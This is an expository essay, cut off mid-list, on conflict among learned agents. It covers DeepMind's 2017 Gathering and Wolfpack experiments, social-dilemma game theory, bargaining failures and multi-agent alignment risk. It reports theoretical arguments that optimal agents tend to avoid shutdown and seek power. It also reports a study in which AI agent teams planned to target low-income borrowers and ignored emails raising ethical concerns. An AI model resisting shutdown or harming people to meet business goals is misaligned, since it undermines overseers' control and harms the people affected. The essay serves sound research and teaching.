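# Emergent conflict and resource competition among learned agents, and what it shows for AI alignment

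## Social dilemmas, learned agents and the question for alignment

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained pairs of small neural networks to collect apples in a simple grid world. The networks in each pair learned to attack each other more often when apples were scarce, even though attacking earned no points in itself. The question for alignment is whether this behavior is evidence about future AI systems.

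Early answers differed widely. TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, suggested that the work could help settle the question in its title, but conceded that the work had no immediate application. In *Artificial intelligence*, a comment for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Loukides (2017) replied that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) hoped that such models would help people understand and manage economies, traffic and ecosystems, and compared the trained agents with the rational, self-interested individual of economic theory. How fair each reading is depends largely on what the agents were and how they came to fire.

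### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Nobody shows it the right action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. In the apple game, an apple gave a reward of 1 and everything else gave 0.

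A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The apple experiment, reported by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), used a default γ of 0.99, so an apple a hundred steps away counted for about 0.37 of an immediate one. With γ at 0.9, it would have counted for almost nothing.

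Their agents used a method called Q-learning. For each situation s and action a the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each step of experience corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new situation, max Q(s′, a′) the estimate for the best action available there, and α the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction.

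Some invented figures show how this can teach an agent to attack. Suppose one more hit will remove the rival from the game for a while. The agent's estimate is 1.0 for firing and 1.1 for walking towards the nearest apple, so it would normally walk. But agents in training sometimes act at random, to find out what actions lead to, and this time the agent fires. The reward is 0, but the rival disappears, and the agent, with the apples to itself, now has a best estimate of 3.0. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the estimate for firing becomes 1.0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 3.0 − 1.0) = 1.197, and firing ranks above walking. If γ had been 0, the same experience would have lowered the estimate to 0.9. Firing gains value only because more apples come after it, and nothing in the rule refers to rivals or hostility.

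A grid world seen as pixels has too many situations for a table of such estimates, so Leibo and colleagues used a neural network, called a deep Q-network, to compute them.

Two of these agents learned at the same time. The simplest way to set this up is to give each agent its own reward and its own estimates, and have it treat the other as part of the environment. Agents trained this way are called independent learners, an idea that *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) traces to work Tan published in 1993. For a single agent in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning provably converges on the correct estimates if the learning rate meets certain conditions. That guarantee no longer holds when two agents learn at once, because each agent's learning changes the other's environment. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*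 (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) calls this the moving-target problem.

Leibo and colleagues accepted the problem deliberately, because they wanted to study the social effects of every agent using a particular learning rule, not to find the best rule. They describe the two learners' independence as a kind of bounded rationality, since neither agent reasons about how the other learns. The agents also lacked short-term memory, as Leibo told Bloomberg in a report that TechCentral reprinted, so they could not infer anything about each other's intent. Defection, the usual word for the uncooperative choice, therefore has to mean behaviour that benefits the agent at the group's expense, judged by its effects rather than by intention.

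### Greed and fear

The apple game is a social dilemma, a kind of situation that social scientists have studied for decades. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all do so. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version told by Leibo and colleagues, police hold two suspects in solitary confinement and have enough evidence to imprison each for one year. They offer each suspect freedom for testifying against the other. If the other stays silent, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, both serve two. Whatever the other does, a suspect serves one year less by testifying. So two rational suspects both testify and serve two years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

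When both players face the same options, four payoffs describe the game. R is the reward to each player when both cooperate, and P the punishment to each when both defect. If only one defects, that player receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. Using a formulation by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma when the payoffs meet these conditions:

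- R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation is better than being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: two cooperators together earn more than an exploiter and a victim together.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The condition 2R > T + S excludes games in which the players would do best by taking turns exploiting each other. If T were 7 while R stayed at 3 and S at 0, two players who did this would average 3.5 per round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

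Greed and fear are names for inequalities here, and an agent needs no feelings to satisfy them. Under greed, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Under fear, a player who meets a defector does better to defect as well. The three standard matrices in the paper combine them differently:

| Game | R, S, T, P | R > P | R > S | 2R > T + S | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
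| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 3 > 1 | 3 > 0 | 6 > 4 | yes, 4 > 3 | yes, 1 > 0 |
| Chicken | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 3 > 0 | 3 > 1 | 6 > 5 | yes, 4 > 3 | no, 0 < 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | 4 > 1 | 4 > 0 | 8 > 3 | no, 3 < 4 | yes, 1 > 0 |

All three are social dilemmas, but they call for different remedies. In Stag Hunt, a player who is sure the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect, so reassurance is enough. In Chicken, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, and the danger is that both defect. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

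Researchers define social dilemmas differently. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) keeps the inequalities but applies them to each player separately, which extends them to agents with unequal payoffs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) instead uses the Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. It defines a game as a social dilemma when the "price of anarchy", the best attainable total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, exceeds 1. For the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, these totals are 6 and 2, so the price of anarchy is 3.

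### From a single move to a learned policy

A payoff matrix treats cooperation as a single choice by a player who knows the whole game. Real dilemmas are rarely this simple. A fishing fleet depletes a stock over years, and can do so a little or a lot. Each crew sees and reacts to some of what the others have begun to do, but never sees everything. The matrix also leaves out skill, which Du and colleagues consider the most important omission. A player in a complex environment must learn how to carry out a choice as well as which choice to make. For example, an agent has to learn to aim in order to hit a moving rival, and a payoff matrix does not show how difficult that is.

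Leibo and colleagues therefore recast the dilemma as a Markov game, which moves through many states. At each step all players act at once, and their joint action determines, sometimes with an element of chance, each player's reward and the next state. In Leibo and colleagues' version, each player sees only part of the state.

In this setting, cooperation and defection are learned policies carried out over many steps, not single moves. The researchers classify policies using a measure of behaviour and two thresholds. For the apple game the measure is aggressiveness, which is how often an agent fires its beam per unit of time in which both players are active. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The researchers then play cooperative and defecting policies against each other in every pairing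 and average the long-run payoffs to estimate R, P, S and T. If there are starting states from which these estimates satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

Whether a game is a social dilemma is therefore partly an empirical question. The answer depends on where the thresholds lie and which policies training happened to produce, and better players could change it. The estimated matrix also leaves out which policy is easier to learn, so two games can yield the same matrix even though cooperation is easier to learn in one and defection in the other. Leibo and colleagues based their case for the new framework on a pair of games that differed in this way.

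For larger groups, Du and colleagues replace the four payoffs with two curves, which show the average payoff to cooperators and to defectors for each possible number of cooperators. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, still uses the framework. Its environments include common-pool resources, where it is hard to keep users out and each user's harvest leaves less for the others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the vocabulary of states, policies and rewards to language models. The shared notation can obscure a large difference between the agents, however. The networks of 2017 began with no knowledge and learned only inside the game, whereas a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing before it enters a game.

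### Wrong goals and clashing goals

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Much of it studies one system and the people it serves, and the typical failure is an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The apple agents are a poor example of this failure, because they were rewarded for getting apples and learned to get them. Any harm they did came from interfering with each other as they pursued that goal.

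Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish control problems from cooperation problems in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. A control problem arises when an agent fails to act on the wishes of its principal, the person it acts for. A cooperation problem arises when agents fail to work well together, even if each serves its principal faithfully. In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road to congestion. There is a control problem if a passenger wants the sea view but the car takes the motorway.

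Now suppose that both passengers share their cars' preferences. The motorway is worth at least 3 to each car whatever the other does, and the beachfront is worth at most 2. Both cars therefore take the motorway and cause congestion, although their total payoff would be higher on separate roads. The price of anarchy is above 1, but the game does not satisfy the payoff inequalities of Leibo and colleagues, whichever road is labelled "cooperate" and whichever "defect". Agents can therefore harm one another even in games that do not meet those inequalities.

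Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reserve "conflict" for failures of cooperation between agents with different goals, and use "miscoordination" for failures between agents with the same goal. The apple game is a conflict in their terms. They hold that aligning each agent with a different actor cannot prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge, though theorists dispute how much is left to solve once each agent is aligned. In practice, the same failure can be a problem of both cooperation and control. A designer who wanted peaceful gathering but rewarded only apples would have specified the wrong goal, so the shots would also count as a control problem.

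### Existence claims, directional claims and forecasts

Whether the apple game is evidence about future systems depends on how strong a conclusion one draws from it. One sound case is enough to establish an existence claim, which is a claim that something can happen. Leibo and colleagues make such a claim when they write that "conflict can emerge from competition over shared resources".

A directional claim is that some factor raises or lowers the behaviour, for instance that scarcity makes attacks more frequent. Supporting it requires a comparison in which the other conditions stay the same. A forecast is a more specific claim about how often something will happen in a given real setting, such as how many of the purchasing agents that rival firms deploy next year will sabotage a competitor's agents. Supporting a forecast requires data from that setting or from one known to resemble it.

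Loukides's objection weakens the existence claim most. He argues that an AI's use of a weapon is unsurprising if the game's designers supplied it, and that a developer who wants no shooting should build software that cannot shoot. This objection is valid but limited, because the agents had the beam in every version of the apple game, yet their use of it varied with the supply of apples. The beam's availability therefore cannot explain the variation. Loukides himself takes the research to suggest that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy for winning, and the experiment roughly tested when shooting is efficient.

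The three kinds of claim also differ in external validity, which is how far a finding holds outside the setting in which it was obtained. Extending an existence claim to a more capable system requires an argument that nothing in the new system blocks the behaviour. A directional claim extends only if the same mechanism operates in the new system. In the worked example, firing gained value because the rival's absence left more apples, but an agent that expected retaliation or had absorbed human norms about fair shares might respond to scarcity differently. A forecast requires all of this, as well as knowledge of how often the relevant conditions occur. Hammond and colleagues say the field still needs studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Without such studies, the rate of attacks in a grid world cannot be used to estimate the rate elsewhere.

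## What theory says about conflict over resources

Theorists have proposed several mechanisms that could bring capable agents into conflict. Some theorists ask what agents with very different goals would all want, while others study bargaining and ask why parties fight when fighting leaves both worse off. They also disagree about whether either problem would remain if every agent faithfully served its own principal.

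### Resources as a means to other ends

The apple agents came to value firing only because it led to apples. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the more general argument that some things help with almost any aim, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. An agent that fetches coffee and an agent that proves theorems both do better if they keep running, and both can use money, energy and computing power. An observer can therefore predict some of an agent's intermediate goals without knowing its final ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists further candidates, such as information and protection of the agent's goals from tampering, and suggests that most of them are forms of power.

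If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, agents can compete for a limited resource even though none of their final goals concerns the others. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's formulation into two claims. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals, and the second is that many agents will therefore pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad gives the example that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

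Thorstad mainly argues against a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Ordinary conflict over resources requires much less. An agent can crowd a rival off a shared server without disempowering humanity, so an objection to the stronger claim may not apply to the claim that such conflict will occur.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It uses Markov decision processes, the single-agent counterpart of the Markov games described earlier. Each process has finitely many states, and each state has a reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

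They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they draw reward functions R at random and average the most that any policy could collect from s onwards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward available from s under the reward function drawn. Subtracting R(s) removes the starting state's reward, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and gets 1/2 per step on average, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there can pick the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average, so the power of its starting state is 2/3.

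These figures depend on how one draws the rewards. If every draw rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and count the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and settle in room A or room B, and only its long-run average reward matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Two of them put the 3 on shutdown, and the other four make it better to stay on. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one of every hundred assignments.

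The general result compares two actions, where the options left open by the first include a copy of those left open by the second. A copy here is a set that matches the original once some states swap labels. If the rest of the environment meets certain conditions, the first action is optimal under at least as many reassignments of rewards to states as the second. The proof swaps rewards to pair each assignment that makes the smaller set better with one that makes the larger set better. It follows that, for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, avoiding an irreversible shutdown is better under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man stripped of its usual score, where staying alive is better under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states.

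The result applies only if the agent observes the whole state and follows an optimal policy, and the environment has the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues concede that the symmetries needed for the version covering every discount rate are hard to satisfy, and they construct an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The model also contains only one agent. They conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents present, but they do not yet formally understand when this happens, so the link between keeping options open and fighting over resources remains unproved.

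### From most rewards to actual agents

Thorstad doubts that counting reward reassignments reveals much about behaviour, because an agent maximises the reward function it has, regardless of what it would do under a reshuffled one. The count treats every reassignment as equally likely, but designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a designer who rewards eating dots has not picked a random value for every possible screen.

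Thorstad illustrates the objection with an environment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep forever but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so engineers could neutralise a dangerous agent by offering it Dreamland. This may seem absurd, because a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike. If so, the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's preferences, and the argument about shutdown is unconvincing too.

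Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that in a new situation where the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid it. This partly answers the objection, because training now restricts the possible goals, but training may not produce an agent with one of these goals.

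Thorstad argues that broad training makes wild misreadings of a goal less likely. He reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and the model refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the problem when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent will do after long training for reward.

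Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He models power as the range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about, and shows that on several definitions an agent with randomly drawn goals tends to choose more of it. But many options can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts which one such an agent will choose, because the choice depends on what the agent values. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 has an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 has an expected value of 1/3 from the first and 1/2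 from the second.

The exception is near-absolute power, because an agent offered the ability to bring about almost any outcome would rarely have reason to refuse it, unless it had to give up a lot to get it or its prospects were already good. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little where many strong parties hold each other in check. Most disputes over shared resources are closer to that situation.

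### Two agents with unrelated goals

Several people can have power over the same outcome without competing for it. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends order a pizza, and each would give way if anyone asked for different toppings, so any one of them could get any pizza. If they want different things and will not give way, one person can secure an outcome only if the others cannot block it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

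In *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a series of posts from 2022, Harris and Simon Suo used two agents in simulated grid worlds to study whether AI systems that learn faster than people would compete with people by default. Although the agents' final goals did not conflict, on average the agents became competitive over states that were useful for reaching other goals. For example, suppose each agent wants to reach a different corner. Neither has any use for the other's corner, but a central square gives quick access to both. Harris and Suo later barred the agents from occupying the same cell, which strengthened the instrumental effects.

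Their result supports the claim that unrelated goals can produce competition over means, at least in the settings they tested. How often this happens elsewhere depends on the environment as much as on the goals, since two agents on separate islands may have nothing to take from each other. In a comment, Harris also accepts that the human-AI version is a useful model of a limiting case, but a much less useful model of the transition towards it.

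### Why parties who lose by fighting still fight

Two parties that want the same resource can divide it. Fighting uses up time or equipment, so some division should leave both better off than a fight would. Wanting the same resource therefore doesn't by itself explain why they fight, a puzzle the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side spends 10, win or lose. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. The width of this range, 20, is the total the two sides would spend on fighting.

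Scarcity alone does not eliminate the splits that both sides prefer to fighting. If the prize shrinks to 50, A expects 20 from fighting and B expects 10, so both would still prefer any split that gives A between 20 and 40. Something else has to prevent a deal, and Fearon considers three obstacles.

One cause of fighting is private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A and B must either split a resource worth 100 or fight for all of it, and each loses 10 in a fight. A strong A would win 80% of the time, so it needs an offer of at least 70. A weak A would win 40% of the time and needs only 30. B doesn't know which it faces, considers the two equally likely, and can make one final offer. If B offers 70, A accepts either way and B keeps 30. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B expects 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. The low offer gives B (70 + 10)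 / 2 = 40 on average, so B makes it and accepts an even chance of a fight. A strong A would like to prove its strength, but B can't take its word, because a weak A would gain 40 if B believed the same claim from it.

Parties may also be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the prize is a mine that yields nothing until next year, and by then A's chance of winning a fight will have risen from 60% to 90%. If B fights now, it expects 30. If it waits, A will expect 80 from a fight and accept no less, which leaves B at most 20. B therefore fights now. Both would prefer a deal that gives B 35 and A 65, but next year A would gain by breaking it. The advantage of striking first causes a similar problem. If A would win 75% of the time by attacking first, and B 65%, then A needs 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs 55, which together exceed the value of the prize.

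Stakes may also be indivisible. If A must get either the whole prize or nothing, no split gives it between 50 and 70. Both sides would still do better than fighting if they held a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of winning, or if A took the prize and paid B 35. Fearon considered this obstacle less compelling than the other two, partly because such side payments are often possible. A lottery also raises the commitment problem again, because if A loses the draw, it gets nothing but can still expect 50 from a fight.

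Even without these obstacles, the parties have to agree on one split. If A insists on 68 and B on 48, each demand is reasonable on its own, but together they exceed the prize. Hammond and colleagues note that such incompatible demands can lead to conflict, and point to a long literature on principles for choosing among possible bargains.

### What greater capability would change

Better prediction could bring the two sides' estimates of their chances closer together. Software agents may also be able to inspect each other's code, which people cannot do with each other's minds. *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, a set of slides by Conitzer, gives an example in which two players each submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a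 player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If the other player submits the same program, both get 2. If the other player submits anything else, the first program defects and the other player gets at most 1.

A trivial difference in the code would break this arrangement. Caspar Oesterheld's more robust version cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. Hammond and colleagues caution that many such results remain theoretical and that practical mechanisms for trust are still an open problem.

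Greater capability can also make conflict more likely. If agents lost only 1 each by sabotaging each other, instead of 10, the range of acceptable splits in the original example would shrink to between 59 and 61. No deal would then satisfy both sides if their estimates of their own chances added up to more than 102%. With losses of 10 each, the sum could reach 120% before that happened. Hammond and colleagues warn that stronger offensive cyber capabilities, without matching defences, could make coercion easier and more widespread. Rapid progress could also recreate the problem in the mine example, because a party that expects to fall behind has a reason to act early. An agent that can bind itself to a peace agreement may also be able to bind itself to a threat. The bargaining model therefore doesn't imply that greater capability generally makes conflict more likely or less likely. The effect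 depends on whether agents get better at verifying and committing faster than they get better at attacking.

### Whether aligning each agent is enough

All these bargains could fail even if A and B were each perfectly loyal to a different principal. B's risky low offer, for example, was the best a loyal agent could make with what it knew. Clifton's research agenda on conflict and transformative AI (2020), Critch and Krueger's work on delegation to AI systems (2020) and Dafoe and colleagues' programme for cooperative AI (2020) all treat relations between agents as a problem in its own right.

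Hammond and colleagues share this view and sort the possible failures by what the agents want and by whether cooperation is desirable. Besides conflict and miscoordination, they include collusion, which is cooperation that someone has good reason to oppose. Their example is the German petrol market, where pricing algorithms spread from 2017 and raised margins by 28% in duopolies. A truce between two agents may therefore be desirable or collusive, depending on whether their competition benefited anyone.

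Miscoordination can occur even when every agent behaves correctly by its own standards. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on the Indian convention (pull over to the left). Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers expect such problems to ease as agents become better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict, because a more capable agent can also pursue its user's selfish interests more effectively. For example, an assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, leaving fewer tables for everyone else.

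Conitzer shows that two agents can end up with a poor outcome even when their interests are almost identical. Each agent provides part of a service and chooses a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The lower choice determines the quality of the whole. Each agent receives that quality as its payoff, plus 22 if its own choice was the lower one, or 11 if the choices were equal. If both choose 100, both get 111. But an agent that drops to 90 gets 112, and the other then does better to drop to 80. Whenever both choose the same quality above 0, either can gain one point by going one step lower. The only equilibrium is 0 for both, which gives them 11 points each, about a tenth of the 111 they could have had. Real agents might not follow this reasoning all the way to 0, and Conitzer asks whether human cognitive limits might protect people from such outcomes.

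A team of agents can also behave less ethically than a single agent, even when its members all share a goal. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a 2026 study by Shen, Zhu and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, compared single language-model agents with teams on ten consultancy tasks and two software tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics throughout. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable borrowers and scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. A team using the same model planned to seek out customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. Team members concentrated on their own parts of the work, and some ignored emails from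 colleagues who raised ethical concerns.

The gap was much smaller with the later Claude Opus 4.5, so it isn't a fixed property of teams. The study provides little direct evidence about conflict over resources, since the agents worked for the same client. But it shows that a safety test of one agent can fail to predict how several copies behave together.

One objection to these arguments is that capable, aligned agents would settle disputes for their principals. In the prize example, a fight wastes 20, and an agent that serves its principal well has good reason to avoid its share of that loss. Hammond and colleagues grant that AI systems could search more widely for compromises, monitor agreements and act as mediators. Agents built on the same model might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because each could reason that a near-copy will probably make the same choice. Decision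 theorists disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, since neither agent's choice causes the other's.

The reply is strongest when conflict would come from poor judgement or a failure to find the deal. It is weaker when a well-informed agent would still gain by bluffing or breaking a promise, because loyalty to a principal does not remove those incentives. Peace then depends on ways to verify claims and enforce agreements, which two aligned agents may or may not have. Aligning each agent individually is therefore not sufficient, in principle, to prevent conflict. How much conflict would remain in practice depends on institutions and technology that these models take as given.

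### What training might select

These theories derive behaviour from assumptions about goals and rationality that trained agents may not meet. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they acknowledge that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal, even when they outperform people. Fearon assumes that the parties can make offers and weigh their chances, but the agents competing for apples had no way to propose a split, so their fights were not failed bargains in his sense.

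Even when the assumptions hold, theory often allows several outcomes. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma from Conitzer's slides forever, with discount factor γ. Under a strategy called grim trigger, each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperation earns 2 per round, worth 2 / (1 − γ) in total. A defector gets 3 once and 1 per round afterwards, worth 3 + γ / (1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 0.5 or more, so it can last between fairly patient players. But if both players always defect, neither can gain by changing alone, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

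Which of the two a pair of learning agents will reach depends on what they try early in training, how each responds to the other's changes and what their networks can represent, so this calculation alone does not determine it. An agent without memory, for example, can carry out grim trigger only if the current state shows that the other has defected.

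## The Gathering and Wolfpack experiments of 2017

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of learning agents in two games to find out which behaviour the agents would settle into. The games were Gathering, which is the apple game, and Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt the same prey. The researchers varied first the environment and then the agents, and recorded how often the gatherers fired and how often the wolves hunted alone.

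### The rules and the agents

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which appear as green pixels. Taking an apple earns a player 1 point, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" the rival, which removes it from the game for a set number of steps.

Neither player gains or loses points from a tag. The tagger benefits only if it then collects apples that its rival would otherwise have taken, and every shot uses a step in which it could have moved towards an apple.

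In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf's reward is larger if both are within that radius. The rule reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one can. A wolf defects by capturing the prey while its partner is too far away to be rewarded.

Each player had its own deep Q-network. The network received a colour image of the squares up to 15 ahead of the player and 10 to either side, so the player could not see a rival behind it. The network passed this image through two hidden layers of 32 units each and estimated the value of eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. If each unit takes input from everything in the layer before it, the network has about 34,000 adjustable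 weights.

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. The Gathering agents trained for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. They chose every action at random at first, and the share of random actions fell steadily to one in ten.

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. In Wolfpack, they varied the capture radius and the size of the team reward relative to the reward for a lone capture.

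### When a tag pays

An invented example shows when an attack that earns nothing in itself is worth making. Suppose apples grow at 0.1 per step and one agent can collect at most 0.2 per step. Two peaceful agents share the supply and get 0.05 each. Aiming takes 5 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, and a tag then removes the rival for 25 steps. In those 25 steps the attacker gets the whole 0.1, which is 0.05 per step more than before. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the gain and the cost are:

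gain = 0.05 × (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ²⁹) ≈ 1.06

cost = 0.05 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≈ 0.25

The agent gains about four times as much from the tag as it loses. If γ is 0.8, the gain shrinks to about 0.08, because most of the extra apples come too late to count for much. The loss falls only to about 0.17, because it comes immediately. An agent that discounts future reward this heavily does better to keep picking apples.

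The gain from tagging also depends on how long the rival is out of the game. If that were only 5 steps, the gain at γ = 0.99 would be about 0.23, slightly less than the loss from tagging.

Changing the supply of apples, with γ at 0.99 and a removal of 25 steps, gives these figures:

| Apples grown per step | Each agent's share when both play | Attacker's take when alone | Gain from the tag | Cost of aiming | Net result |
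|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.25 | +0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.11 | 0.49 | +1.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.74 | +0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |

At 0.4 apples per step, each agent already collects as fast as it can, so removing the rival gains nothing. Tagging stops being worthwhile at about 0.32. The net gain from tagging is higher at 0.2 than at 0.1, because the attacker has more to take. The example therefore predicts only that attacks will stop when apples are plentiful, not that they will keep increasing as apples become scarcer.

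The example assumes that the rival never dodges or fires back and that aiming always succeeds. It also assumes that apples grow at a constant rate, whereas in Gathering an apple's regrowth timer starts when a player takes it. The agents learned by trial and error and did not do this calculation.

### What the agents learned

Leibo and colleagues measured defection in Gathering by aggressiveness, the rate at which an agent fired. After 40 million steps, agents trained with slow-growing apples and long removals fired often, while those trained with fast-growing apples or short removals fired less. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed an agent's rate of fire, the rate almost always rose.

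The 2017 paper attributes high aggression in one place to scarcity or long removal, and in another to the two in combination. The worked example supports the combination, since tagging a rival isn't worthwhile if apples are scarce but the rival returns almost at once, or if the removal is long but there are enough apples for both. The paper also calls the removal time the "conflict cost", which can confuse readers because a longer removal harms only the victim and benefits the attacker.

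In Wolfpack, the measure was two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, which equals the share of captures made with only one of the two wolves present. A larger team bonus and a larger capture radius both led to more joint captures. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. They either met first and then hunted together, or whichever wolf found the prey waited for its partner before capturing it.

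The effect of the team bonus is more informative than that of the capture radius, because the measure of cooperation itself depends on the radius. If the radius covered the whole grid, every capture would count as joint, even if the wolves ignored each other. So some of the extra "cooperation" at larger radii could come from the scoring, without any change in how the wolves hunt.

### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

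These results show that the environment changed behaviour, but they do not establish that either game is a social dilemma. For that, the researchers had to estimate the payoffs R, P, S and T. They used a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis, which treats a few whole policies as single moves and finds the payoffs by simulation. As Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explain, this is useful when a game has too many strategies to list. For Gathering the procedure was as follows:

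1. Sort the policies. Those from environments with plentiful apples and short removals counted as cooperators, and those from environments with scarce apples and long removals as defectors.
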